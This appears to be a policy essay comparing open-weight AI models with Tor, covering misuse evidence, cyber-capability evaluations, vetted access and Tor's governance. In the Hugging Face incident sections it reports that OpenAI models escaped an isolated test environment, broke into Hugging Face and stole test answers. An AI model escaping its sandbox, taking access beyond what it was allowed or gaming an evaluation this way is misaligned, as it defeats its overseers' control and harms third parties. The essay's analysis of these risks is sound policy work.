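Claims about broader effects are harder to assess. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the increase AI caused. According to OODA Loop's summary of the article, TeamT5 also couldn't always identify the model. CybersecAsia's list includes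 one group that used DeepSeek to write attack code, another that used a model TeamT5 only believed to be DeepSeek, and another that posed as security engineers to use Anthropic's closed Claude Code.

Closed models can cause serious incidents too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that a closed American model's safeguards hindered Hugging Face's security team as it investigated the attack, so the team used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead. A count of attacks alone would leave out defensive uses like this one.

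### What the best open-weight models can do in cyberattacks

Tests are a better guide than real cases to what a model could help attackers do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first analysis of how well the leading open-weight models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from problems for people with little security experience to eight that required more than ten years of it.

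The researchers also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and they estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all the steps. Each model started with access to the network and had ten attempts.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it matched an older closed model, Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46 per attempt, compared with about $85 for either closed model. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, but it cost only $1.19 per attempt. Safeguards did little to hinder the tests of either open-weight model.

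Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, soon did considerably better. AISI tested it with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

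The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its success rate in the simulation was one in ten, but anyone who has the weights can try again. If the attempts are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten succeeds. On a real network, though, earlier attempts might alert the defenders. The simulated network had no defenders or security software, and its designers had built in a route through it.

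Kimi K3 did much worse at turning known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. It never reached the hardest stage, making the browser run the attacker's own code, in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no verified successes on the hardest set of problems.

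Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It refused none of the attack tasks. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. But Anthropic found a much smaller difference when it asked models to write working attacks on software flaws. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts and Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in 14%. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones, so it has an interest in this comparison. Even so, its result is a reason not to judge a model's overall cyber capability by one kind of task.

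An assessment from the summer is a poor guide to the models people will be able to download a year later, because AI cyber capability is growing quickly and open-weight models have followed closed ones within months. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take human experts, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Two closed models then beat that trend by a wide margin, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

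At least one developer has changed a release because of this risk. In October Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general programming skills, as ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

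### What is known about biological risk

There is less public evidence about biological weapons. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, so an open-weight model that nearly matches a closed one at hacking may not be as useful as the closed one for work with pathogens.

The US company Thinking Machines tested this more directly before releasing its Inkling models. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes tests of what the models knew about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. An outside organisation, FAR.AI, also tested them for dangerous capabilities. Staff then fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, because users could do the same after release. These versions gave no help with dangerous tasks beyond what existing open-weight models gave.

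This is a sensible test of whether one release increases the risk, but it leaves the total unknown. The company published no scores, and a model can be no worse than its competitors even if all of them are dangerous. The test also has the baseline problem described earlier, since small increases from one release to the next can add up.

Casper and colleagues note that several leading companies have reported that their closed models are approaching critical risk thresholds, and conclude that open-weight models could soon cross such thresholds. They also cite experiments in which developers greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering its training data, although one attempt with a different model was ineffective. There is thus no good basis for saying whether current open-weight models could help someone cause a pandemic.

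### Concealing an offender and supplying an ability

A tool *conceals* an offender if it makes an act harder to trace to the person who did it. It *supplies capability* if it lets someone do something they otherwise could not do, or could do only with much more time, money or help. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether an offender would still want the tool if nobody were ever caught. A burglar would still want a key to the house, but would have no use for a mask.

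This difference matters for the claim that the harm from Tor is bounded. Concealment can lead to more crimes, because fear of arrest deters people, and it can let offenders continue for longer. But someone using Tor still has to know how to commit the crime. A tool that supplies capability can make each crime worse and let people commit serious crimes they couldn't have committed without it, so the harm to expect is no longer limited by what people can already do.

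Suppose Tor also let a user type in the name of a company, and the network would break in and return its files. Volunteers would still run the relays, and the maintainers would still be unable to tell a dissident from a thief. Yet few people who defend Tor today would defend this version for the same reasons. They would first want to know how good it was at hacking and what it could break into. So Tor is acceptable partly because it does not supply the ability to hack, and not only because its maintainers cannot choose their users.

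Suppose someone publishes the weights of a model that can only disguise its user's writing style. Both whistleblowers and blackmailers could use it to avoid recognition, and its developer could not monitor it or take it back. But it would give blackmailers no new secrets and no new way to threaten anyone, so Tor's record would be a reasonable guide to its harms. The comparison between Tor and open-weight models therefore depends more on what a tool enables people to do than on whether it uses AI, or even whether its maker can withdraw it.

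Most real models fall between these imagined cases. The group behind LAMEHUG could probably have written the commands itself, so Qwen may have added little to its abilities. The hacker whom Unit 42 studied was more successful without the model. AI mainly saves people like these time, which still matters if it lets one person attack hundreds of targets. A beginner gains more from the same model because it can supply skills they lack. Image models are the clearest example of new capability, since an offender with no artistic or technical skill can use one to make realistic abuse imagery.

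### The objection from onion services

Onion services complicate this distinction because they do more than hide people. A drug market connects buyers with sellers they would never otherwise have met. An abuse forum gives its members images and advice, and some forums now also distribute the modified models used to make more images. Kidflix offered its subscribers a large collection of abuse videos. People would still want these services if nobody were ever caught, so by the burglar test they supply capability.

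One answer is that Tor users get the capability to do harm from other people, not from Tor. A buyer on a drug market needs a seller who has drugs and is willing to mail them. That seller can make a mistake, cheat the buyer or turn out to be a police officer, and a market can offer only what its members can provide. Someone running a capable model on their own computer needs no accomplice. Any number of people can also use the model at once, while a criminal with rare skills can serve only so many customers.

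This answer only partly succeeds. Without onion services, some of these people would not have found each other, and the victims of what they did together were harmed no less because the capability came from another person. The distinction is therefore one of degree. Browsing through an exit relay provides almost nothing but concealment, onion services also give access to other people's abilities, and a model that can carry out an attack supplies the ability itself. Someone can reasonably accept the bounded-harm premise for browsing, doubt it for onion services and reject it for a sufficiently capable model.

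Harm can be bounded for society and still be serious and irreversible for a victim, such as a child whose abuse circulates online for decades. The premise is that such crimes happen one after another, so police, child-protection groups and lawmakers have time to respond before the total harm to society becomes catastrophic. That is plausible for a concealment tool like Tor, but it fails if a single misuse can do irreversible damage on a very large scale.

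### When a rare harm outweighs many common ones

Suppose that a tool leads to *n* additional ordinary crimes a year, each causing an average harm *s*, and also carries a yearly probability *p* of a catastrophe that causes a loss *L*. The expected yearly harm is

*E* = *ns* + *pL*.

Suppose a concealment tool leads to 20,000 additional crimes a year, each causing one unit of harm, and has no chance of causing a catastrophe. Its expected harm is 20,000 units a year. A second tool, which adds capability, leads to only 2,000 such crimes a year but also has a 1-in-500 chance each year of causing a loss of 50 million units. Its expected harm is 2,000 + 100,000 = 102,000 units a year, about five times as much. But in 499 years out of 500, its observed harm would be only a tenth of the concealment tool's.

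The result depends heavily on *p*. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 5,000, the capability tool's expected harm would be 12,000 units, less than the other tool's. The two tools' expected harms are equal at about 1 in 2,800. Ten years without a catastrophe would barely help distinguish a 1-in-500 yearly risk from a 1-in-5,000 one, because a tool with the higher risk has a 98.0% chance of going that long without a catastrophe, and a tool with the lower risk has a 99.8% chance.

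All the numbers in this example are invented, and most of the real ones are unknown. Counts such as the IWF's give a minimum for some ordinary crimes, but they don't show how many would have happened without open-weight models. Nobody has measured *p* or *L* for a biological or cyber catastrophe. In cybersecurity, it is unclear even whether open-weight models raise or lower *p*, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

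One objection to this kind of calculation is that it could condemn almost any technology, because anyone can multiply a small invented probability by a large invented loss and get an alarming result. That is a good reason to ask for evidence of how a particular model could lead to a catastrophe. Kimi K3's results are evidence that it can help someone break into a small, poorly defended network, which is far easier than disabling a country's power grid. Mishcon de Reya argues that the case for restricting open weights becomes much stronger once models consistently outperform human experts at attacking computer systems.

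But the objection doesn't establish that *p* is zero, and publishing weights makes a mistake about *p* unusually hard to correct. If Tor turned out to be far more dangerous than anyone had thought, the people who run it could change it or shut it down. The developer of an open-weight model has to estimate the risk before release, without any experience of public use. If the estimate is too low, people will still have the weights, and some may have fine-tuned the model to be more capable.

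## Whether the benefits require access for everyone

Tor's defenders have a strong reason to let everyone use it, because it makes each user anonymous by hiding them among many others. An AI model can work for one person even if nobody else uses it, so defenders of open weights have to rely on other benefits to justify giving everyone access.

### Why anonymity needs a crowd

Two people who want to keep an email secret can encrypt it without anyone else's help. Hiding that they are in contact is harder, because if they are the only people using an anonymity network, anyone who sees them connect to it knows who is talking to whom. *Anonymity Loves Company* (Dingledine and Mathewson, 2005) bases its case for an open network on this difference. It defines an *anonymity set* as everyone who, as far as an attacker can tell, might be the person doing something of interest. Each new user enlarges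 the set and so protects the existing users, even if the new user never communicates with them.

If an organisation built an anonymity network only for itself, every connection from the network would be linked to that organisation. This problem led the navy to open Tor to the public. The Tor Project's *Online Anonymity with Tor* (2009), a set of slides for the FBI, gives the example of a suspect who concludes that a visitor "Looks like a cop" when a police officer visits the suspect's website through a private network.

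The same thing would happen to dissidents. Suppose 50 dissidents in one country want to publish articles anonymously, and the police can see who connects to an anonymity network but not what they do there. Suppose also that one in ten users is online at any given time.

| | Network for vetted dissidents only | Network open to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the country | 50 | 200,000 |
| Chance that a given user is a dissident | Certain | 1 in 4,000 |
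| People online when an article appears | 5 | 20,000 |

On the vetted network, the police would have five suspects for each article. Connecting to the network would be enough to identify someone as a dissident, even before an article appeared.

This example assumes that all 20,000 people look equally suspicious, but Dingledine and Mathewson warn that users who behave differently from the rest get less protection. If only 2% of users read the language of the article, the police can narrow the 20,000 to 400. A crowd also gives little protection against an attacker who can watch both ends of a connection. But a dissident is still much safer among 400 people than among five. Dingledine and Mathewson treat ease of use as a security feature because, if only experts can use the software, they can hide only among other experts.

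The crowd does not have to include criminals. If 5% of the 20,000 people online were criminals and all of them left, the dissident would still be hiding among 19,000. Dingledine and Mathewson argue that disreputable users make a network less safe. Such users give powerful attackers a reason to unmask everyone to find a few, and a network that seems likely to be shut down has trouble keeping its users. "The more script kiddies, the worse for the normal users," they write, referring to unskilled hackers who use other people's tools.

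So the crowd argument shows only that Tor needs many varied users. To show that it must also admit criminals, Tor's defenders have to explain why nobody can remove criminals without driving away other users. One reason is that any check would also deter ordinary people. If nine in ten of them refused to prove who they were just to read the news, the crowd of 20,000 would shrink to 2,000.

### Why a body that vets users is a danger to them

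Limiting Tor to approved users would also require someone to check them. Whoever did this would have a list of users that a government could demand, a thief could steal or an employee could sell. Dingledine and Mathewson make a similar point about commercial services that send all their customers' traffic through one server. Customers have to trust these companies both to resist intruders and not to reveal what their customers do. Tor spreads this trust over many independent relays, but a vetting office would concentrate it again.

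Officials can pressure such an office without going to court. In 2015 Kilton Library in New Hampshire was the pilot site for a plan to put Tor relays in public libraries. Local police, encouraged by the Boston office of the Department of Homeland Security, warned the library that people used Tor mainly for crime, and the library took its relay offline. *Support Tor and Intellectual Freedom in Libraries*, a campaign page by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, calls the warning false. The library could shut down only its own relay, so the rest of the network kept running. If it had held a list of approved users, similar pressure might have been enough to expose them.

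An honest office would also have trouble deciding whom to approve. It would have to ask applicants for evidence that they were dissidents, and those in the most danger would have the most reason to withhold it.

### The civil-liberties case and the replies to it

Civil-liberties groups add that people have a right to the privacy Tor provides, whether or not they are in danger. Amnesty International's *What is Tor and how does it advance human rights?* (2024) bases this right on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Amnesty also has a practical interest in Tor, because Russia, Iran and China block its websites. In 2023 it began publishing its research through an onion service as well. The ACLU of Washington, a state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, supports Tor as part of its work on privacy, free speech and access to information.

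During the Kilton dispute, Devon Chaffee of the ACLU of New Hampshire told Motherboard that human rights activists, domestic violence victims and reporters needed Tor. She also objected to police discouraging libraries from supporting a network that the State Department helped fund. In a remark published by Privacy SOS, she argued that towns do not close public parks just because people sometimes commit crimes in them. The EFF similarly argues that criminals can use Tor "like any other tool" but that its benefits are real.

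The Tor Project says that weakening Tor would also hurt victims of abuse. Some survivors face stigma in their own communities, so they need privacy to seek support from one another.

Child-protection groups and investigators don't generally deny these benefits. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Law enforcement e-mails highlight entrenched camps in Tor debate*, a spokesperson for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement accepted that Tor was legal and had legitimate uses, but said that its protections attracted criminals and that the agency would keep pursuing them. That is close to the position of Tor's defenders, who want the police to investigate offenders and leave the network alone.

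The Canadian Centre for Child Protection argues that the distribution of child sexual abuse material on Tor is not inevitable and that the Tor Project should act against the sites involved. The comparison with a park is weak here, since police can patrol a park and the town can lock its gates at night. The children in the images also have a claim to privacy, and each new viewer violates it again. The argument that Tor users need a crowd to hide in does not fully answer this objection, because people using Tor to browse the ordinary web would still have a crowd without onion services.

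### What users gain from having the weights

Suppose that a developer gives a model's weights only to 50 hospitals. Each hospital can analyse its records just as well as if everyone had the model, and the small number of users does not put any patient at risk of exposure. The hospitals therefore lose almost nothing from the restriction, whereas the 50 dissidents on a private network would be in serious danger. A larger group of users would find more flaws and write more supporting software, but the model would still work without them.

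Open weights have other benefits. The law firm Mishcon de Reya uses them when data, such as legally privileged material, can't leave its own systems, and for analysis that a regulator or court may want to check. Researchers can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas a company can change or retire a hosted one. Open models are also widely used, doing about a third of the world's AI work but earning about 4% of the money, according to a Mozilla report cited in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026).

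Independence from a supplier or its government became a more pressing concern in 2026. In June the US government used export controls to block the distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, adds that officials also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol at first. No government can cut off a model already on a customer's own servers. But the customer still depends on a developer for the next version, and the developers of the most capable open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

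The argument about coercion applies to AI models much better than the crowd argument does. A government can order an AI company to hand over records of what its customers asked, or to stop serving a country. As with Tor, the people with the most to fear from such orders are also the least able to pass vetting. A dissident who wants to analyse leaked documents privately may have no safe way to prove who they are, and only public release is sure to reach them.

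Hospitals, law firms and laboratories can identify themselves, so a developer could license the weights to them and refuse everyone else. But the developer would struggle to keep the weights from spreading, and a single leak would make the model public. If each licensee had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with ten licensees and 63% with 100.

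In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, Alec Muffett describes a similar scheme that went badly. AT&T, which owned the Unix operating system, gave universities the source code for research under strict legal conditions. People largely ignored the conditions and passed copies around. This suggests that developers have three realistic options: publish the weights, share them with a very small group, or keep them on their own servers. Only the last two might exclude criminals, and neither gives thousands of organisations their own copies.

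### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known example of an open-weight model helping defenders comes from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable unreleased model and others to test how well they could exploit software flaws (OpenAI 2026). The models ran in an isolated environment that could install software only through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and worked their way to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts datasets as well as models, might have the answers to the test, so they broke into its systems and took the answers from a database.

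Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses language models to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible, reports that the security team then had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. The team first sent them to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

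The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the team did it without sending the attack data, which included stolen passwords and keys, outside the company.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, and he had already opposed restrictions on them. The company was more cautious in its disclosure, writing that the incident is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own systems before an attack.

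### Whether vetted access would have served as well

OpenAI and Anthropic already offered models with fewer restrictions to security professionals they had approved. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack.

Applying to the programme during the attack would probably have been too slow. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, which gives the terms at about the time of the incident, the company aimed to answer applications within two business days. The intruder had moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The programme also did not cover Fable, and Anthropic acknowledged that approved users might still find legitimate work blocked.

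But Hugging Face advises preparing a model in advance, so the fair comparison is with a vetted account also arranged in advance. With such an account, Claude Opus might well have done the analysis. The main remaining difference is that Hugging Face would have had to send an outside company a record of how to break into its systems, along with any passwords the record contained. Anthropic required approved customers to let it retain their data, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* did not exempt customers from retention by default. If Hugging Face had chosen OpenAI, it would have sent this evidence to the company whose models were responsible, without yet knowing that they were.

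The two companies have since changed their programmes:

- Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now has three levels of access and aims to reply within seven business days. The company reviews every applicant for the highest level with the US government. It also plans to let eligible organisations keep their data in cloud storage that they control, which would remove part of the privacy problem.
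- OpenAI now lists incident response among the uses of its lower level of access. But its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, keep their standard safeguards at that level, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

When Anthropic assesses an applicant, it also considers "the risk that access could be compelled", which means that someone might force an approved organisation to share its access. Tor's defenders are concerned about coercion too, but of whoever does the vetting, which in this case is Anthropic itself, rather than of its customers.

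Vetted access would therefore have worked fairly well for Hugging Face if the company had applied early and accepted the loss of confidentiality. It would be less useful to an organisation that never expected an attack or could not get approval. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, ran into similar refusals in his own tests and advises defenders to keep an open-weight model in reserve. Mishcon de Reya says that running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do some authorised security testing, but thinks that tiered access with real accountability would be better than a choice between unrestricted and closed models.

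Hugging Face needed its own copy of GLM-5.2 but did not need everyone else to have one. Public release was the only way to get a copy without applying for it. It also gave the model to attackers, who can use it without waiting for an incident. The attack came from closed models, so this incident shows that open weights can help defenders, but not whether they help defenders more than attackers.

### The Clipper Chip and the case against control points

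Some defenders of open weights would object to a vetting scheme even if it worked, because it would give a company or a government too much control over a general-purpose tool. Coin Center, an American group that advocates for cryptocurrency, applies this objection to AI, encryption and digital money. *America Should Out-Open China* (Van Valkenburgh, Agrawal and Pieper, 2026) describes the question common to all three as "whether lawful technology may exist without a government-accessible chokepoint".

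Van Valkenburgh and colleagues use the Clipper Chip as their precedent. The US government proposed the chip in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls, and would have kept access to the keys so that it could listen with legal authority, an arrangement called key escrow. They argue that criminals and hostile states would never have chosen encryption that the government could unlock, and that strong encryption already existed and would have kept spreading anyway, so the chip would have weakened security only for people who obeyed the rules. The plan failed. Van Valkenburgh and colleagues see the same mistake in the refusals that Hugging Face met, and they call safety rules that bind defenders but not attackers "friendly fire".

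They accept that open technologies will help criminals as well as dissidents. But they argue that fallible people with concentrated power are more dangerous than "a handful of criminal syndicates", so the law should punish bad conduct instead of controlling everyone's tools in advance. They also cite the related argument that publishing code is protected speech.

The comparison with Clipper has several weaknesses. Clipper would have given the government a way into people's private calls. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers does not change the software people already have, and they can decline to use its model. A closer equivalent to Clipper would be a law requiring every privately run model to report its user's requests to the government. One can oppose such a law without believing that developers should publish their weights.

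Encryption also mostly conceals information, whereas some AI models give people new capabilities. And the claim that concentrated power is worse than a few criminal gangs depends on the gangs being able to do only limited damage. If one of them could use a model to cause a catastrophe, concentrated power might be the lesser danger. So this argument for open weights can't be used to show that the damage would be limited, because it already assumes that.

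Muffett's objection is more practical. He compares attempts to secure model weights with three failed attempts to control Unix source code, cryptography, and copied music and films. He concludes that openness eventually wins and that companies should compete by giving their work away and innovating faster. But three failures chosen because they resemble one another do not show that every control fails. A control can also be useful before it fails. If keeping a dangerous model closed delays public access by even four months, defenders with early access can use that time to repair the flaws it can find. Mishcon de Reya, which agrees that capabilities spread regardless, accepts that closed weights "may buy time".

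A similar dispute concerns what a company can still do after releasing a model. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update published weights. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, replies that revocation works only against a company's own customers, and that the attackers Amodei worries about "were never customers". This is true of some attackers but not all, since OpenAI's safeguards blocked some requests from the hacker in China whom Unit 42 studied.

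### The industry letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, while the Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models, 25 companies and organisations published a letter against restricting open weights. The original version of the letter is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the security company CrowdStrike and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

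The letter argues mainly on economic grounds that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. On safety, it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that would stay hidden in a closed one. It concedes that published weights "are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but says prohibition is the wrong response.

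None of these benefits requires criminals to have access. Competition requires many developers and customers, and scrutiny requires many researchers. Criminals get access too because, as with Tor, nobody has a good way to exclude them while admitting everyone else.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories. OpenAI and Google added their names within days, according to Masnick (2026) in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 250 names, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic. OpenAI's signature is a little surprising because earlier that month its head of strategy, Dean Ball, had suggested that open models would lead to "full AI communism", as Van Valkenburgh and colleagues recount.

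Many signatories would profit from what they recommend. Axios notes that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, has the opposite interest. It says it does not want a ban and considers open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But it wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Masnick replies that Anthropic's proposals would ban everything that makes open models good.

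## What Tor's maintainers can control and what they refuse to control

One premise of the case for keeping Tor open is that its maintainers cannot exclude criminals without destroying the good it does. Much of this is true because of how the software works. Nobody at the Tor Project can find out who visited a site, locate the server behind an onion service or delete a file from it. But Tor's developers, relay operators and directory authorities decide what traffic exit relays carry, which relays belong to the network and which versions of the software work on it. They could use some of these powers against criminal sites but choose not to.

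The maintainers' lack of control over Tor is partly deliberate. According to Collier's *Infrastructural power*, Tor's designers left out the usual means of control both on principle and to keep the people who build and run the network from becoming targets. A government gains little by threatening a developer who has no records to hand over. When the maintainers say they cannot do something, that leaves open whether any anonymity network could do it, and whether they would do it if they could.

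### What exit relays refuse to carry

Tor's default exit policy, which operators can change, allows web browsing. The Tor Project's *Abuse FAQ* explains that the policy blocks the standard port for outgoing mail, because of spam, and the usual file-sharing ports, because the network can't handle the load. Tor's design also prevents the most common way of flooding a website with junk traffic.

Tor's developers restrict some uses because people would abuse them, and the restrictions apply to dissidents as well as spammers. The software can enforce these rules without identifying the sender or reading the message, which also makes them easy to get around. A user can still send a ransom note from a webmail account, and the Tor Project tells exit operators to expect complaints about this.

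An operator who refuses to connect to a particular website has almost no effect on the network, since users' software picks one of the other 2,900 or so exits. No exit policy affects onion services. The Tor Project's *Expectations for Relay Operators*, last updated in December 2025, also tells operators not to look at or alter traffic, which rules out filtering by content. One operator told Collier that they wanted to kick out botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, but believed that European law protects only operators who leave the traffic alone.

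### How websites can refuse Tor

Any website can refuse visitors from Tor, because the Tor Project publishes the addresses of its exit relays. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI recommend using this list. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Cyber Activity Originating from Tor*, first issued in 2020, gives organisations three options: block all Tor traffic, monitor it and block what looks suspicious, or block it from some services and allow it to others. It cautions that blocking also affects legitimate users, such as soldiers overseas who use Tor to hide from foreign governments while they vote. Attackers can avoid the block by hiding their location with another service.

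The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020) goes further and recommends blocking Tor unless this would shut out significant numbers of legitimate users. It calls Tor traffic "overwhelmingly malicious" but gives no figures. Even if the description is accurate, most Tor users may not be malicious, because one automated program looking for weaknesses can send more requests than thousands of readers.

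Blocking Tor can shut out legitimate users, as it did in Mexico. Nájera and Trujillo (2025) report in *Mexican government partially unblocks secure internet* that 21 government agencies blocked Tor, which an estimated 20,000 people in the country use. The government said it could not tell ordinary Tor users from automated ones, though it had itself set up a mailbox on Tor for reporting corruption. In May 2025 the next administration declared that it had no policy or documented justification for blocking the main government site, and by July the site was open to Tor users. The government's open-data site remained blocked, and the platform that replaced the corruption mailbox does not accept Tor connections.

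Blocking is easier to justify on sites that store files. Most of the CSAM that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection finds through onion services is on such sites. In a study for the Centre, Barker, Neufeld and colleagues read offenders' posts on 15 Tor forums and found that the offenders preferred hosts that accept uploads through Tor (*Uncovering and Overcoming Offender Tactics for Distributing Child Sexual Abuse Material*, 2026). They then tested 93 hosts that had stored CSAM, and about two thirds accepted uploads through all three exit relays they tried.

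One host, run by the French telecoms company Free, stored nearly half of the material that the Centre's software detected from 2018 to 2020. People could upload large files there through Tor without an account. After the Centre published this in 2021, Free deleted the files the Centre had reported and limited uploads to its own internet customers. This closed a major channel for abuse imagery without any change to Tor, but it also stopped everyone else from uploading files there anonymously.

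Websites can treat Tor users differently without banning them. The Tor Project suggests letting them read a site but requiring them to register before they post. *TorPolice* (2017), a research proposal, would go further by having users obtain anonymous permissions, which websites could use to limit each person's activity. This would help against spam and automated attacks, where abusers are identifiable by their volume of activity. It would do little about someone who downloads a few illegal files, because that person's use of Tor looks like anyone else's.

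### How Tor removes relays

The maintainers act most forcefully against hostile relays. A relay's operator can try to alter traffic or watch it for clues to users' identities, so the Tor Project's Network Health team looks for relays that do this and proposes their removal. According to the project's *How to deal with bad relays*, seven of the nine directory authorities usually apply the team's proposals and the other two apply none. Seven are enough to remove a relay, because it needs five votes to stay in the network and only two authorities could still vote for it.

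The directory authorities don't require proof to reject a relay. The Tor Project expects them to judge whether it is "a net help or a net harm", using clues such as its operator's behaviour and its internet provider's history. In November 2021 a relay operator asked what some rejected relays had done wrong if there was no evidence against them. In *Recent rejection of relays*, Georg (2021), who had announced the removals, declined to give details because of what he called an "ongoing arms race" with attackers. An operator also objected that so much management could make the Tor Project a regulated online platform in Switzerland and the European Union. Georg replied that volunteers ran the network, and asked whether Tor should keep relays that were attacking its users. He later added that a majority of the directory authorities, not his team alone, had rejected the relays.

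The maintainers intervene for other reasons too. The Tor Project's *Safeguarding the Tor network* calls relays harmful if they are connected with a for-profit cryptocurrency scheme, partly because such schemes threaten the network's integrity. Tor's rules also forbid any operator to run more than a fifth of the exit capacity. *Tor Exit lifecycle*, a draft proposal by Gus, GeKo and Hiro (2025), would introduce new exit relays in stages so that attackers could not set up many of them quickly.

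All of this protects Tor's users from relays, but it doesn't protect the people those users might harm. For example, the directory authorities can remove a relay that spies on visitors to an abuse forum, but the forum stays online.

### What a software update can end

Software updates give the developers their broadest power. The authorities remove relays that run unsupported versions, so a change to the relay software eventually reaches nearly the whole network. In 2021 the Tor Project ended support for its older type of onion service. Its *Protocol overview* describes the old and new designs as incompatible, and they use different address formats, so every site using the old design needed a new address to stay reachable through Tor.

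The change affected newspapers and abuse sites equally, and both could continue by moving. The abuse sites evidently did, since after the change they still made up about a fifth of onion domains in the samples that Nurmi and colleagues read. The developers can therefore shut down a whole class of onion services, but doing so once may not keep abuse sites away.

The new design also made abuse harder to measure. Levine and Lynn, who work on technology against online child exploitation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, objected to this while the older design was still in use. In *Tor Hidden Services Are a Failed Technology, Harming Children, Dissidents and Journalists* (2020), they accused the Tor Project of refusing "to even keep track of the problem". The change also made it harder for a hostile relay to discover a dissident's private site, so it doesn't show that the developers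 wanted to hide the extent of abuse.

### The Canadian Centre's campaign

When a child-protection group finds abuse images on an ordinary website, it can send a removal notice to the company that hosts them. Nobody knows who hosts an onion service, so the Canadian Centre for Child Protection sent its notices to the Tor Project, including some of its leaders. For each of ten periods between March and September 2024, the Centre's figures give the number of onion services hosting CSAM and the number of images and videos. The Guardian's *Privacy at a cost* (2025) gives a total of more than 19,000 notifications, presumably by counting individual reports.

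The Centre saw no meaningful response and made its case public in August 2025. Lloyd Richardson, its director of technology, told The Guardian that the design prevents the Tor Project from removing anything "and they refuse to change it". The Centre pointed out that the Tor Project had organised its volunteers and changed its software when the network was under threat. It argued that the Tor Project could do the same for children, so the issue was one of values and responsibility, "not a question of technical feasibility".

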